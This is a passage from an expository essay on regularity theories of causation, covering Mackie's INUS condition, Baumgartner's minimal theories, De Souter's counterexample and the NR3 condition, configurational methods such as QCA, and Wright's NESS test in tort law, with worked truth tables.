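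If striking a dry match in oxygen is sufficient for a flame, then so is striking a dry match in oxygen while singing. A sufficient condition stays sufficient whatever one adds to it, so Mackie required every conjunct to be non-redundant. A list of alternatives likewise stays necessary whatever one adds to it. If every fire involves a short circuit or a stove, then every fire involves a short circuit, a stove or a song. Mackie never required every *alternative* to be non-redundant, but Graßhoff and May do. They require the list to be *minimally necessary*, meaning that at least one of the alternatives is present whenever the effect is, and that no shorter list taken from it has this property.

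To see what this does to the hooters, we can leave out X and Z and suppose that C is enough by itself for both effects:

A ↔ C ∨ D

B ↔ C ∨ E

C, D and E can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations (1 for present, 0 for absent):

| Row | C | D | E | A | B | A ∧ ¬D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
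| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ∧ ¬D is present only in rows 3 and 4, and B is present in both, so A ∧ ¬D is sufficient for B. It is also minimally sufficient, because in row 6 A is present without B, and in row 8 D is absent without B. The other minimally sufficient conditions for B are C and E. The full list of alternatives is therefore

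(A ∧ ¬D) ∨ C ∨ E ↔ B.

This is true, and by Mackie's definition it makes A an INUS condition of B. Now try leaving out one alternative at a time:

- Without A ∧ ¬D, the list is C ∨ E. It still covers all six rows in which B is present.
- Without C, the list is (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ E. It misses row 2, where C and D are present and E is absent. B occurs, but the presence of D makes A ∧ ¬D false.
- Without E, the list is (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ C. It misses rows 5 and 7.

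So A ∧ ¬D can be removed from the list, but C and E cannot. The remaining list, C ∨ E, is minimally necessary, since C alone misses rows 5 and 7 and E alone misses rows 2 and 4. A does not appear in it. Whenever A ∧ ¬D is present, C is also present and accounts for B, but C sometimes accounts for B when A ∧ ¬D is absent.

David Papineau (1978), in *Salmon, Statistics, and Backwards Causation*, had proposed a very similar test. In his terms, the drop in pressure *eclipses* the falling barometer as a cause of rain. Whenever the sufficient set of conditions containing the falling barometer is present, so is another sufficient set containing the drop in pressure, but the second set is sometimes present without the first, for instance where nobody owns a barometer. Papineau used this to explain why researchers control for other factors. Among occasions with the same drop in pressure, a falling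 barometer does not make rain any more likely, as we should expect if it belongs only to an eclipsed set.

*A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation* (Baumgartner, 2013) argues that Mackie's INUS theory and Wright's NESS test both stop minimising too soon, because they remove redundant conjuncts but keep redundant alternatives. This criticism is fair to Mackie but less fair to Wright, whose test assumes directed causal laws and therefore has another way to exclude the hooters.

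### When the repair fails

Everything depends on row 2. Suppose that C and D never occur together, so that nothing ever sets off the Manchester hooters at five o'clock except the time. Rows 1 and 2 then never happen. In the six remaining rows, C is present exactly when A ∧ ¬D is, and two lists are equally good:

C ∨ E ↔ B

(A ∧ ¬D) ∨ E ↔ B

Both lists are minimally necessary, and the second includes the hooters. Collecting more data will not remove the hooters from the second list, because that list already covers every case in which the Londoners leave.

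Row 1 would not be enough for Graßhoff and May's version, because E is present in that row and the second list covers it. Papineau's test is slightly easier to satisfy, since it requires only that C sometimes occur when A ∧ ¬D does not, and row 1 is enough for that. But it also fails if C and D never occur together. Papineau gives the example of a virus and a skin infection that always occur together and are followed by a fever. The virus may cause the fever by causing the infection, or it may cause the two independently, and the pattern of occurrences does not settle which. Papineau suggests consulting a theory of the underlying mechanisms and asking what would happen if the virus or the infection occurred without the other. A doctor would do the same, but this goes beyond the regularities among the three factors.

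The original example is easier to deal with than the simplified one, because C sets off the Manchester hooters only in combination with X. It is enough for the Manchester machinery to break down one afternoon while the Londoners go home as usual, so no fire drill at five o'clock is needed. Such days must be common, and Baumgartner requires only that they occur at some time, past or future. It is still strange that whether the Manchester hooters cause Londoners to go home should depend on whether the hooters ever break down. If they had never failed, and nothing else had ever set them off, few people would conclude that they had been causing Londoners to go home.

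### How alternative causes give the formula a direction

Minimal lists also help with the problem of direction. C guarantees B, but B guarantees only that at least one of the alternatives was present, and that may have been E rather than C. Baumgartner calls this the non-symmetry of determination and uses it to distinguish effects from causes. The effect is the single factor on one side of the biconditional, and its causes are in the list of alternatives on the other.

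The table shows why we cannot simply swap the two sides. B ∧ ¬E is sufficient for C (rows 2 and 4), and so is A ∧ ¬D (rows 3 and 4). But to treat A and B as causes of C, we would need a list of such conditions that was also necessary for C, and no such list exists. Rows 1 and 5 have the same values for A, B, D and E and differ only in C, so no combination of these four factors can account for C in row 1. If we later find the causes of C, a list of them will cover every case of C, and the conditions containing A and B will be redundant in it.

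Critics of regularity accounts have raised a related problem about negation. "If A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", yet nobody thinks that the absence of an effect causes the absence of its cause. Baumgartner replies that only formulas of the right shape, with alternative sufficient conditions on one side and one factor on the other, describe causes. Suppose a house burns if and only if there is a short circuit near flammable material or an overturned stove. Then it does not burn if and only if there is no overturned stove and no short circuit, or no overturned stove and no flammable material. This formula also has the right shape, and it has the same direction as the first, since the absences of the causes account for the absence of the fire.

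One might object that causes have alternative effects just as effects have alternative causes. A true biconditional could then list alternatives on both sides, and its form would not distinguish causes from effects. Baumgartner answers that if a complete cause is sometimes followed by one effect and sometimes by another, it determines neither. Such a cause is not deterministic, and regularity accounts are about deterministic causes. This reply is consistent, but it means that the account of direction, like the INUS condition itself, does not extend to indeterministic causes.

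The account also requires every effect to have at least two alternative causes. If the yellow fever virus and a lack of immunity are together the only sufficient condition for yellow fever, then the disease is present exactly when they are, and the formula does not show which is the cause. Baumgartner accepts this limit. To identify the cause in such a case, one must either find another cause of one of the factors or use something else, usually the order of time. He also accepts that his theory would fail in a nearly empty universe containing only a common cause and its two effects, because all three factors would always occur together. He replies that the actual world is far more complicated, and that the theory analyzes causation in the actual world.

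Causation between types can run in a circle even though it has a direction. For example, high unemployment reduces spending, which reduces profits, which leads employers to lay off more people. Baumgartner therefore holds only that causation between factors need not run both ways, leaving open that it sometimes does.

### Remaining non-redundant as factors are added

An investigator can only remove the redundant alternatives from a list that includes the right rivals. Suppose that scientists studying B have measured A, D and E, but have never thought of C. They discover that A ∧ ¬D and E are each minimally sufficient for B. They also find cases like row 2, in which B occurs without either, so they add a placeholder Y for causes they have not found:

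(A ∧ ¬D) ∨ E ∨ Y ↔ B.

To investigators who have not discovered C, A ∧ ¬D appears to make a difference to B. Once they add C to the list, A ∧ ¬D becomes redundant and drops out. To count as a cause, something must therefore remain non-redundant however many further factors one adds to the best current list, a requirement that Baumgartner calls permanence.

In 2008 Baumgartner used non-redundancy to define causation between factors. A *minimal theory* of B is a minimally necessary list of at least two minimally sufficient conditions for B, all of them occurring close enough to B in space and time. A is *directly* relevant to B if it is part of a minimal theory of B and remains part of it however the set of factors is extended. A is *indirectly* relevant to B if a chain of directly relevant factors leads from A to B. The definition includes indirect relevance because more distant causes are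 redundant once the nearer ones are listed. If F causes C and C causes B, then C is present whenever F is, so F is redundant in a list that contains C.

The 2013 definition is a little different. A factor is a type-level cause of an effect if and only if

1. it is part of a minimal theory of the effect over some set of factors; and
2. for every suitable expansion of that set, there is still a minimal theory of the effect that contains it.

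The two definitions give different results for switches. Suppose a railway switch sends a train along the left or right track, and both tracks lead to the same station. The switch's position is a cause of the train being on the left track, which is a cause of its arrival. Under the 2008 definition, this chain makes the switch's position a cause of the arrival. The 2013 definition gives the more plausible result that it is not a cause, since the train arrives whichever way the switch is set and no minimal theory of the arrival contains the switch's position.

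Permanence is hard to establish because nobody can check every expansion of a set of factors. Baumgartner regards this as the ordinary uncertainty of science. He reports May's finding that investigators can sometimes recognise a spurious condition early because its parts can never both fail. In the table, this is true of A ∧ ¬D, since D never occurs without A. The parts of a genuine joint cause, such as a match being struck and being dry, can usually both fail, since a match may be both unstruck and wet.

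A more serious difficulty is defining "suitable". The new factors must be logically independent of the old ones, must not be parts of them or made up of them, and must correspond to reasonably natural kinds of event. Without a restriction like this, one could invent a factor that is present whenever E is, and also whenever C is present on a Tuesday, and find a minimal theory that includes it. Baumgartner admits that nobody has made the restriction precise and assumes that it is met. The definition is therefore subject to Hume's problem of deciding which similarities among events count.

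The same problem affects Baumgartner's treatment of coincidences. Imagine that Harold Bride, the junior wireless operator on the *Titanic*, lit the only Havana cigar of his life just before the ship hit the iceberg. Then whenever Bride lights a Havana, a ship sinks. If we ask about shipwrecks in general, the cigar is redundant, because the only time Bride lit one, a ship also hit an iceberg, and such collisions sink other ships too. But if we ask only about the sinking of the *Titanic*, the lighting of the cigar, the collision and the sinking each happened once, and they happened together, so none of them counts as a cause of any other. Baumgartner concludes that we have described the event too narrowly and should consider ocean liners as a class. That is sensible advice, but we cannot determine from the regularities alone how broad the class should be.

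### Actual causes and active routes

These definitions concern factors, and Baumgartner derives claims about particular events from them, reversing the order of Mackie's book. The 2008 paper proposes, roughly, that one event caused another if the first belongs to a minimally sufficient condition for the second that consists entirely of type-level causes, all of which were present.

This does not yet exclude the sultan's mother, who resolved to smash the jar if it was still intact in ten minutes. Let P be the prince's throw, R her resolution, M her throw and J the breaking of the jar. Suppose neither ever misses. Then J ↔ P ∨ R. Her resolution is sufficient for a broken jar, it is a type-level cause of broken jars because it sometimes leads her to throw, and it was present, so it was a cause of the breaking by the 2008 definition.

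To deal with such cases, Baumgartner borrows the idea of an *active causal route* from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock and adapts it to regularities. An active route from one factor to another is a chain of factors in which

1. each factor belongs to a direct minimal theory of the next; and
2. on the occasion in question, each factor is present together with everything else it needs to make up a minimally sufficient condition for the next.

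An event a is an actual cause of another event e if and only if a and e are instances of some factors A and E that meet two conditions. A must be a type-level cause of E, and for every suitable expansion of the set of factors, an active route must lead from A to E through a and e.

If we consider only P, R and J, the mother's resolution still seems to be on an active route, since R leads straight to J. But the definition requires the route to survive when we add more factors. Once we add M, there are two steps to consider:

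M ↔ R ∧ ¬P

J ↔ P ∨ M

The only way from R to J is now through M, and M requires that the prince not throw. He did throw, so M is absent and the route from R is inactive, while the route from P to J is still active. The prince's throw was therefore a cause of the breaking and the mother's resolution was not, a result Mackie's theory could not produce.

The result depends on treating P ∨ M as the direct theory of J. In this small model, P ∨ R is also minimal, and the regularities do not determine which of the two is direct. Baumgartner assumes that either a larger model, with alternative causes for each factor, or the order of events in time will settle this. If the mother throws just after the prince and her ball arrives too late, the model needs another factor, such as whether the jar is already broken when her ball arrives. Baumgartner notes that accounts based on structural equations also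 need such a factor.

Symmetric overdetermination is simpler. Lightning and cigarettes are both type-level causes of barn fires, and here each was on an active route to the fire, so both caused it. The account needs no clause requiring one to be absent for the other to count as a cause.

Since the definition begins with types, the verdict on one occasion can depend on what happens on others. In an electrical version of one of Baumgartner's examples, an engineer's test sends a surge towards a lamp and also trips a breaker that blocks the surge, so the lamp stays lit. If the test is the only thing that ever produces surges, none ever reaches the lamp. The lamp is then lit whenever it has power, and the test is not a cause of its being lit. If lightning also produces surges from time to time, the tripped breaker sometimes keeps the lamp from going out, so the test becomes a type-level cause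 of the lamp's being lit. The test is then on an active route to that effect even on a day without lightning.

Many philosophers think that whether one event caused another depends only on those events and what connects them. They will take this as a refutation, while Baumgartner takes it as a reason to doubt their intuition. It is hard to see what else a regularity theorist could say, since an account on which causes are instances of regularities makes other occasions relevant. But the lamp is a harder case than the dinosaurs. In the dinosaur case, events elsewhere were only supposed to provide the regularity that the meteor instantiated. In the lamp case, a storm on another day makes a test that did nothing to light the lamp count as one of the causes of its light.

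## Whether regularities alone can fix what causes what

A reductive regularity account implies that the regularities among factors determine which of them are causes. In 1971 Kim further objected to Mackie that the same regularities can fit two incompatible causal structures. If so, something besides the regularities must determine which structure is real.

### Two circuits that behave alike

De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, illustrates Kim's objection with a pattern that we can picture as the behaviour of a lamp. Two wall switches can each be up (A, B) or down (¬A, ¬B), and a third switch can be on (C) or off (¬C). The lamp is lit (E) in five of the eight combinations:

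| Row | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two different circuits would produce this table. Both have a branch that carries current when the wall switches are both up and another that carries current when they are both down. They differ in a third branch, which needs C together with either ¬A or B:

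(A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C) ↔ E

(A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (B ∧ C) ↔ E

Row 2 is the only row in which the lamp is lit while the wall switches are in different positions, so it is the only row in which the third branch matters. Both ¬A ∧ C and B ∧ C are present in that row, each is minimally sufficient for E, and each completes a minimally necessary list. The requirement that Graßhoff and May added to Mackie's theory therefore doesn't help us choose between them.

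We also cannot accept both ¬A ∧ C and B ∧ C as causes. C would then have to make a difference as part of ¬A ∧ C while all the other branches were absent. That is impossible, because whenever ¬A ∧ C is present, so is another branch, either B ∧ C if B is up or ¬A ∧ ¬B if B is down. An electrician could inspect the wiring behind the wall, but on a reductive account whatever the electrician finds there must consist of more regularities.

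### Difference-making pairs

Baumgartner and Falk (2023) give the most developed reply in *Boolean Difference-Making*. It depends on their revised regularity theory, which first connects non-redundancy with the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect.

Consider a simpler lamp, which is lit if A is on and either B is on or C is off:

(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C) ↔ E

| Row | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
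| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A *difference-making pair* for a factor consists of two rows that meet three conditions:

1. The factor and the effect are both present in one row and both absent in the other.
2. The rest of the factor's conjunction is present in both rows.
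3. Every other alternative on the list is absent in both rows.

To find a pair for A as a part of A ∧ B, we need two rows in which B is on and A ∧ ¬C is absent. In row 1 all three switches are on and the lamp is lit. In row 5 A is off, B and C are still on, and the lamp is out. Since nothing else on the list could account for the change, A must. Row 2 could not replace row 1, because C is off there and A ∧ ¬C would light the lamp by itself. The full set of pairs is as follows:

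| Factor | As part of | Pairs of rows |
|---|---|---|
| A | A ∧ B | 1 and 5; 1 and 6 |
| B | A ∧ B | 1 and 3 |
| A | A ∧ ¬C | 4 and 6; 4 and 8 |
| ¬C | A ∧ ¬C | 4 and 3 |

Baumgartner and Falk prove that a true biconditional of this form has no redundant conjuncts or alternatives if and only if every factor has such a pair everywhere it occurs. The Manchester hooters have no such pair, because it would have to include a moment when the hooters sound but it is not five o'clock and there is no fire drill, which never happens.

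This gives regularity theorists a version of the controlled experiment that does not mention causes. An experimenter would require all other *causes* of the effect to be absent. A reductive definition cannot refer to causes, so it requires the other *sufficient conditions on the list* to be absent. The rest of the theory is meant to handle the possibility that the list is wrong.

### Redundant biconditionals

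Baumgartner's earlier work distinguished causes from effects by the form of the biconditional. In the hooters table, for example, one cannot write the time of day as a minimal list of conditions drawn from its effects. Baumgartner and Falk found other cases in which one can write a cause this way.

Suppose a city gets electricity from a wind farm and a nuclear plant. It has power (D) if the farm is running (F) and the wind is blowing (W), or if the nuclear plant is running (N). An alarm sounds (L) if either the farm or the plant is not running:

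(F ∧ W) ∨ N ↔ D

¬F ∨ ¬N ↔ L

These two biconditionals imply a third:

(¬F ∧ D) ∨ ¬L ↔ N

If the city has power while the farm is down, the electricity must come from the nuclear plant. If the alarm is silent, both the farm and the plant are running. Conversely, whenever the nuclear plant is running, one of these two conditions holds. The third biconditional has the right form and contains nothing redundant, so the earlier definition wrongly counts the city's having power and the alarm's silence as causes of the nuclear plant's running. The same problem occurred in about 35% of the causal structures that Baumgartner and Falk had a computer generate at random.

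Their solution is to look for redundancy among whole biconditionals. A set of biconditionals is *structurally minimal* if it is logically equivalent to the conjunction of all the non-redundant biconditionals that hold among the factors, and removing any member would break that equivalence. Here the third biconditional can be removed because it follows from the other two, which are both needed. Without the first, the second and third would allow the city to have no power while the farm was running in a strong wind. Without the second, the first and third would allow the alarm to stay silent while the farm was down and the nuclear plant was running.

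The biconditional from effects to cause is the one removed because, in a deterministic system, the factors without causes in the model fix the values of all the others. The biconditionals from causes to effects therefore account for the whole pattern, and any in the other direction add nothing.

But this works only if the model includes enough factors. If nobody records the wind, the city sometimes has power and sometimes doesn't when only the farm is running, so no biconditional for D is true. The biconditional for N then no longer follows from anything else, so structural minimality does not remove it. Baumgartner and Falk therefore keep Baumgartner's requirement of permanence, but apply it to biconditionals in a structurally minimal set. Whether a biconditional is redundant depends on the others, so nobody can identify the causes of one effect by studying that effect alone.

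### The reply to Kim

Adding factors is also how Baumgartner and Falk propose to deal with ambiguous patterns. In the lamp with two wall switches, let X be a fuse in the branch that carries current when both are up. As long as the fuse is intact, the two circuits behave identically. Now suppose it blows, and someone puts both wall switches up and turns C on:

- If the third branch needs ¬A ∧ C, no branch carries current and the lamp is out.
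- If the third branch needs B ∧ C, the lamp is lit.

De Souter works through the expanded table for the circuit with ¬A ∧ C. It has sixteen rows, and only one minimal biconditional fits:

(A ∧ B ∧ X) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C) ↔ E

B ∧ C has dropped out because it is no longer sufficient. It had seemed sufficient only because A ∧ B always lit the lamp in the smaller table.

Some apparent ambiguities do not need resolving. Suppose a fire starts in a room if and only if there is a cigarette or a spark, and the alarm sounds if and only if there is a fire or someone presses the test button. Then the alarm also sounds if and only if there is a cigarette, a spark or a press of the button. Both statements about the alarm can describe one causal chain, with the fire as the nearer cause and the cigarette and the spark as the more distant ones. Baumgartner and Falk call this a *functional* ambiguity, as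 opposed to a *causal* ambiguity like that of the two circuits.

The same regularities also fit a structure in which the cigarette and the spark each produce the fire and the alarm separately. Every deterministic chain has a common-cause alternative of this kind. Baumgartner again answers by adding factors and checking whether the link between the fire and the alarm still holds. For instance, if a sprinkler sometimes prevents a dropped cigarette from starting a fire, we can check whether the alarm still sounds in those cases.

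None of this guarantees that adding factors will always produce a single answer, but Baumgartner and Falk assume that it will. Their principle of *causal uniqueness* is that every complete pattern of occurrences corresponds to exactly one causal structure. A pattern is complete if it covers factors on every causal path. They admit that invented toy worlds can violate the principle but set them aside, as Baumgartner had set aside the nearly empty universe.

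De Souter considers this a convincing reply to Kim, whose examples are very simple. But the reply could also protect the theory from any counterexample, because defenders can always blame an ambiguity on missing factors. Baumgartner and Falk do not explain why only simple structures should be ambiguous, or how complex a structure must be before an ambiguity counts against the theory.

### De Souter's counterexample

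De Souter therefore sets a standard of complexity high enough that a defender could not reasonably ask for more. It has two requirements:

1. Every alternative on every list contains a factor that appears nowhere else in the model.
2. Every effect has at least one alternative made up entirely of such factors.

In a circuit, the first requirement means that every branch has its own fuse, and the second means that a separate branch can light the lamp however the shared switches are set. The effect can then be present or absent for every combination of the shared factors. This resembles an ideal experiment, in which the experimenter can set a variable regardless of its usual causes, but the definition does not mention experimenters or causes.

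De Souter's counterexample meets both requirements and is still ambiguous. It has the shape of a triangle: one factor causes another, and the two then act together to cause a third. For example, a heat wave (H) causes a blackout (B) if the grid is short of capacity (G), and a fallen tree (T) causes one too. Milk in a fridge spoils (S) if there is a heat wave and a blackout and nobody moves the milk (U), or if the milk was already contaminated (K):

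T ∨ (H ∧ G) ↔ B

K ∨ (H ∧ B ∧ U) ↔ S

The same pattern of occurrences also fits a model that keeps the first biconditional but replaces the second with

K ∨ (H ∧ T ∧ U) ∨ (¬T ∧ B ∧ U) ↔ S.

On the rival model, the *absence* of a fallen tree helps to spoil the milk. The regularities allow this because, if the power is out (B) and no tree has fallen (¬T), a heat wave must have caused the blackout, and the milk spoils if nobody moves it. ¬T ∧ B is sufficient for the bad milk only because it implies a heat wave. The same kind of inference made the Manchester hooters look like a cause.

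Requiring minimal necessity excluded the hooters, but it does not exclude the rival model. If we put all the alternatives on one list, we can drop H ∧ T ∧ U and ¬T ∧ B ∧ U because H ∧ B ∧ U covers every case they cover. But we can equally well drop H ∧ B ∧ U and keep the other two, since every blackout in a heat wave happens either with a fallen tree or without one. Both shortened lists are minimally necessary. Structural minimality does not distinguish between the models either.

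It is hard to believe that the world contains no causal triangles, since many conditions help to bring about another condition and then make its effects worse. De Souter also shows how to generate infinitely many similar counterexamples by adding links between the heat wave and the blackout, or a link between the heat wave and the milk. Causal uniqueness may still be true, but on this evidence Baumgartner and Falk's criteria for regularities do not pick out the one correct structure.

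### A third non-redundancy condition

De Souter adopts a solution that Jiji Zhang and Kun Zhang proposed for other reasons. Mackie had applied the idea of non-redundancy to conjuncts, and Graßhoff and May had applied it to alternatives. Zhang and Zhang's solution applies it to the *factors* on a list.

A set of factors *determines* an effect if, whenever two occasions match on every factor in the set, the effect is either present on both or absent on both. A biconditional meets the third non-redundancy condition, NR3, if it meets the two earlier requirements and no proper subset of the factors on its list determines the effect.

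The rival list for the spoiled milk mentions K, H, T, U and B, but T is redundant. If we know whether the milk was contaminated, whether there was a heat wave, whether the power was out and whether anyone moved the milk (K, H, U and B), we know whether it spoiled. The rival list therefore violates NR3. The correct list mentions only those four factors and needs all of them.

According to *Causal minimality in the Boolean approach to causal inference* (2019), the abstract of a conference talk, NR3 corresponds to an existing minimality condition for causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams that connect causal relations with probabilities. The abstract also argues that the reasons for going beyond Mackie's form of non-redundancy are equally reasons for adopting the stronger NR3, so regularity theorists should either accept it or give up their minimality constraint altogether.

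A regularity theorist has a principled reason to resist, however. NR3 amounts to a stricter test for difference-making, in which every *other factor* on the list must stay the same across the pair. Baumgartner and Falk require only that the rest of the factor's conjunction be present and the other *alternatives* absent. The two tests disagree about a pair of days like this:

| Day | Tree fallen (T) | Heat wave (H) | Blackout (B) | Milk left there (U) | Contaminated (K) | Milk spoils (S) |
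|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Friday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These two days are a difference-making pair for the absence of a fallen tree by Baumgartner and Falk's test, because B and U are present on both days and the rival list's other alternatives, K and H ∧ T ∧ U, are absent on both. They are not such a pair by the stricter test, because the weather also changed.

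The objection is that the change in the weather should not matter. According to regularity theories, a factor usually brings about an effect only as part of a conjunction. The only conjunction on the rival list that includes the heat wave is H ∧ T ∧ U, which was absent on both days. So the weather cannot explain why the milk spoiled on Monday and not on Friday, and there is no need to hold it fixed. De Souter says that Zhang and Zhang granted that this was a reasonable response and did not refute it.

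De Souter answers that the heat wave did act as part of a conjunction, H ∧ B ∧ U, which is not on the rival list. This conjunction is sufficient for the milk to spoil, and it was present on Monday and absent on Friday. De Souter proves that the stricter test is equivalent to requiring that *every* sufficient conjunction made up only of the other factors be absent in both cases, whether or not it is on the list. The test is therefore consistent with the principle that factors act in conjunctions.

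This seems right. If the list under examination decides which alternatives count, a wrong list can pass simply by leaving out the correct alternative.

NR3 does not resolve Kim's ambiguity, since both descriptions of the lamp mention A, B and C, and no two of these determine whether it is lit. Resolving the ambiguity still requires the fuse. NR3 does remove the known counterexamples, but De Souter has not proved that it is enough for every structure that meets the standard of complexity, though computer simulations have found no exception. The choice of NR3 is also fairly recent. In an earlier talk, *Refining regularity theories of causation through informativeness*, De Souter proposed a different remedy, a criterion of informativeness based on how easily evidence could falsify a model.

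### Reductive or applicable

Even a theory that identified every type-level structure correctly would have to be applied to particular cases. In *A Regularity Theory of Causation* (2024), Andreas and Günther built a theory on Baumgartner's non-redundant regularities, aiming to keep it reductive. In a second paper from the same year, they argue that neither their theory nor Baumgartner's can be both reductive and applicable to the standard examples.

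The small model J ↔ P ∨ R from earlier relates the broken jar (J) to the prince's throw (P) and the resolution of the sultan's mother (R). In that model, her resolution wrongly counted as a cause until we added her own throw. But J ↔ P ∨ R remains true and non-redundant after the addition, so we cannot detect the missing factor by applying the requirement of permanence. To apply the theory with confidence, Baumgartner therefore has to assume that the model is *complete*, meaning that it leaves out no factor or direct regularity.

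Let M be the mother's throw and Q the prince's ball striking the jar. Suppose that the complete model is

P ↔ Q

R ∧ ¬P ↔ M

Q ∨ M ↔ J.

The first line has no direction, for the same reason as the formula for yellow fever. Baumgartner would look for another cause of the throw or the strike, such as a servant who sometimes fires the same ball from a cannon. But if the model is complete, there is no other cause to add. We could assume that the throw causes the strike, but then the account is no longer reductive. If we instead allow that the model is incomplete, we cannot be sure that the mother's resolution was idle.

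Another of Andreas and Günther's examples shows how a complete model can contain too little variation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it coming, ducks and is unhurt. Suppose the hiker in the complete model ducks exactly when a boulder comes. Then the hiker is never hurt, so no factor makes a difference to whether they are hurt. Baumgartner's theory correctly implies that the boulder did not cause the hiker to remain unhurt, but it also wrongly implies that ducking did not.

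A defender might answer that these models are only sketches, and that in the actual world balls strike jars for many reasons and hikers sometimes fail to duck. Andreas and Günther similarly suggest that the model of an example could be an *abstraction* from a larger one in which every effect has several causes, provided that the verdicts about the remaining factors stay the same. They leave the details for further work. It will be hard to say which larger model a sketch simplifies without relying on what we already believe about its causes. In the second paper, they give up on reduction and take the direction of each law as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a revision from January 2026, reports the dilemma without answering it.

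### Finding causes in data

Baumgartner and Falk sought a better definition partly to provide a foundation for *configurational comparative methods*, which look for combinations of factors that are sufficient or necessary for an outcome. Researchers have used the best known of these, qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), in hundreds of studies, mostly in the social sciences. A newer method, coincidence analysis, is explicitly based on the INUS theory and its later refinements, as the paper *Coincidence analysis* explains for researchers who study how health services adopt new practices.

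In the simplest version, a researcher records which factors are present in each case in a table like those above, then picks out the combinations that always come with the outcome and removes whatever is redundant. De Souter cites a 2024 study by Haesebrouck of why some EU member states gave more support to Ukraine. Haesebrouck found that states did so if they faced a strong threat from Russia, or if they had both military investment and public support. Public support is then an INUS condition, because it is not enough without the investment, and states that face a strong threat support Ukraine even without public support. A method that estimated the effect of each factor separately could easily miss this.

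Real data rarely contain every combination of factors. Five factors can combine in 32 ways, so a study of the EU's 27 members cannot observe them all. Researchers must therefore decide what to assume about the unobserved combinations. QCA offers a conservative solution that assumes nothing about them, a parsimonious one that uses any assumption that simplifies the result, and an intermediate one that uses only the assumptions that existing knowledge supports. *Missing nurses cause missed care*, a study of why nurses in Austrian hospitals leave some care undone, derives all three and cites the methodologist Duşa's view that a proper intermediate solution is better than the parsimonious one at recovering a known causal structure.

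The INUS definition is a reason to prefer the parsimonious solution, because a factor that could be dropped has not been shown to make a difference. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency* makes the related point that researchers who wanted only reliably sufficient conditions would have no reason to remove anything, since a longer conjunction is at least as likely to be sufficient as a shorter one.

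Data also contain errors and unmeasured influences, so researchers usually accept combinations that occur with the outcome in most cases. Baumgartner and Falk hold that a causal conclusion from such data becomes better supported if it still holds as more factors are added. They also recommend that users of both methods check whole biconditionals for redundancy, which requires studying several effects together. Researchers using QCA normally study a single outcome, which they choose in advance, so they do not have to work out from the table that the threat from Russia led to support for Ukraine and not the other way round.

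## Wright's NESS test in the law

A court hearing a claim for damages has to decide whether a defendant's conduct was among the causes of a particular injury, and Wright designed the NESS test for this question. The court does not usually have to work out which factors cause which effects in general, so Wright could take for granted much of what Baumgartner and De Souter try to derive from regularities.

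### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

The idea behind the test predates both its name and the INUS condition. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré adopted Mill's view that causes come in sets. They called a condition causally relevant if it completes a set of conditions that are jointly sufficient for the result. Wright and Puppe point out in *Causation: Linguistic, Philosophical, Legal and Economic* (2016) that Mackie knew of this work when he developed the INUS condition, and that Honoré later said Mackie had "applied our idea".

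German criminal lawyers independently reached a similar view. Karl Engisch argued in 1931 that an act causes an outcome if laws of nature connect the two, whether or not the outcome would have happened anyway. He did not specify the logical form of the connection. Ingeborg Puppe did so in 1980, without having read Hart and Honoré or Mackie.

Hart and Honoré treated causal relevance as only a first step. They mainly wanted to explain why people pick out one or two of the relevant conditions as *the* causes, and they restricted their test to fit everyday judgements. They did not apply it to people's reasons for acting, for example, or to someone who merely gave another person the opportunity to do harm. At first they also refused to count a driver's excess speed if all it did was bring the car to the scene of an accident at the wrong moment, but they dropped this restriction after Mackie criticised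 it.

Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, revived the test, named it and removed the restrictions. On his view, the speeding was one of the causes of the accident if the accident would not have happened had the driver arrived a minute later. Whether the driver should pay damages is a separate question, and the answer may be no, because speed limits do not exist to keep people away from particular places at particular times. Lawyers often use "proximate cause" or "legal cause" for both questions, and Wright tries to separate them in much of his work.

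The separation helps explain why Owen was willing to excuse the railway in *Kingston* if lightning had started the other fire. Wright's *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) treats such an exception as a limit on liability. With a lightning fire, the owner would have lost the property even if nobody had done anything wrong, and so has a weaker claim to compensation. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability* (2022) argues that courts often apply this limit without acknowledging it, because they confuse it with the but-for test.

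### What the test requires

In its 2001 wording, the test requires a cause to be "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions", and this set must have been enough to produce the consequence. So C was a cause of E if and only if C belonged to some set of conditions S such that:

1. every condition in S was present on the occasion;
2. S was sufficient for E;
3. the rest of S, without C, was not sufficient for E.

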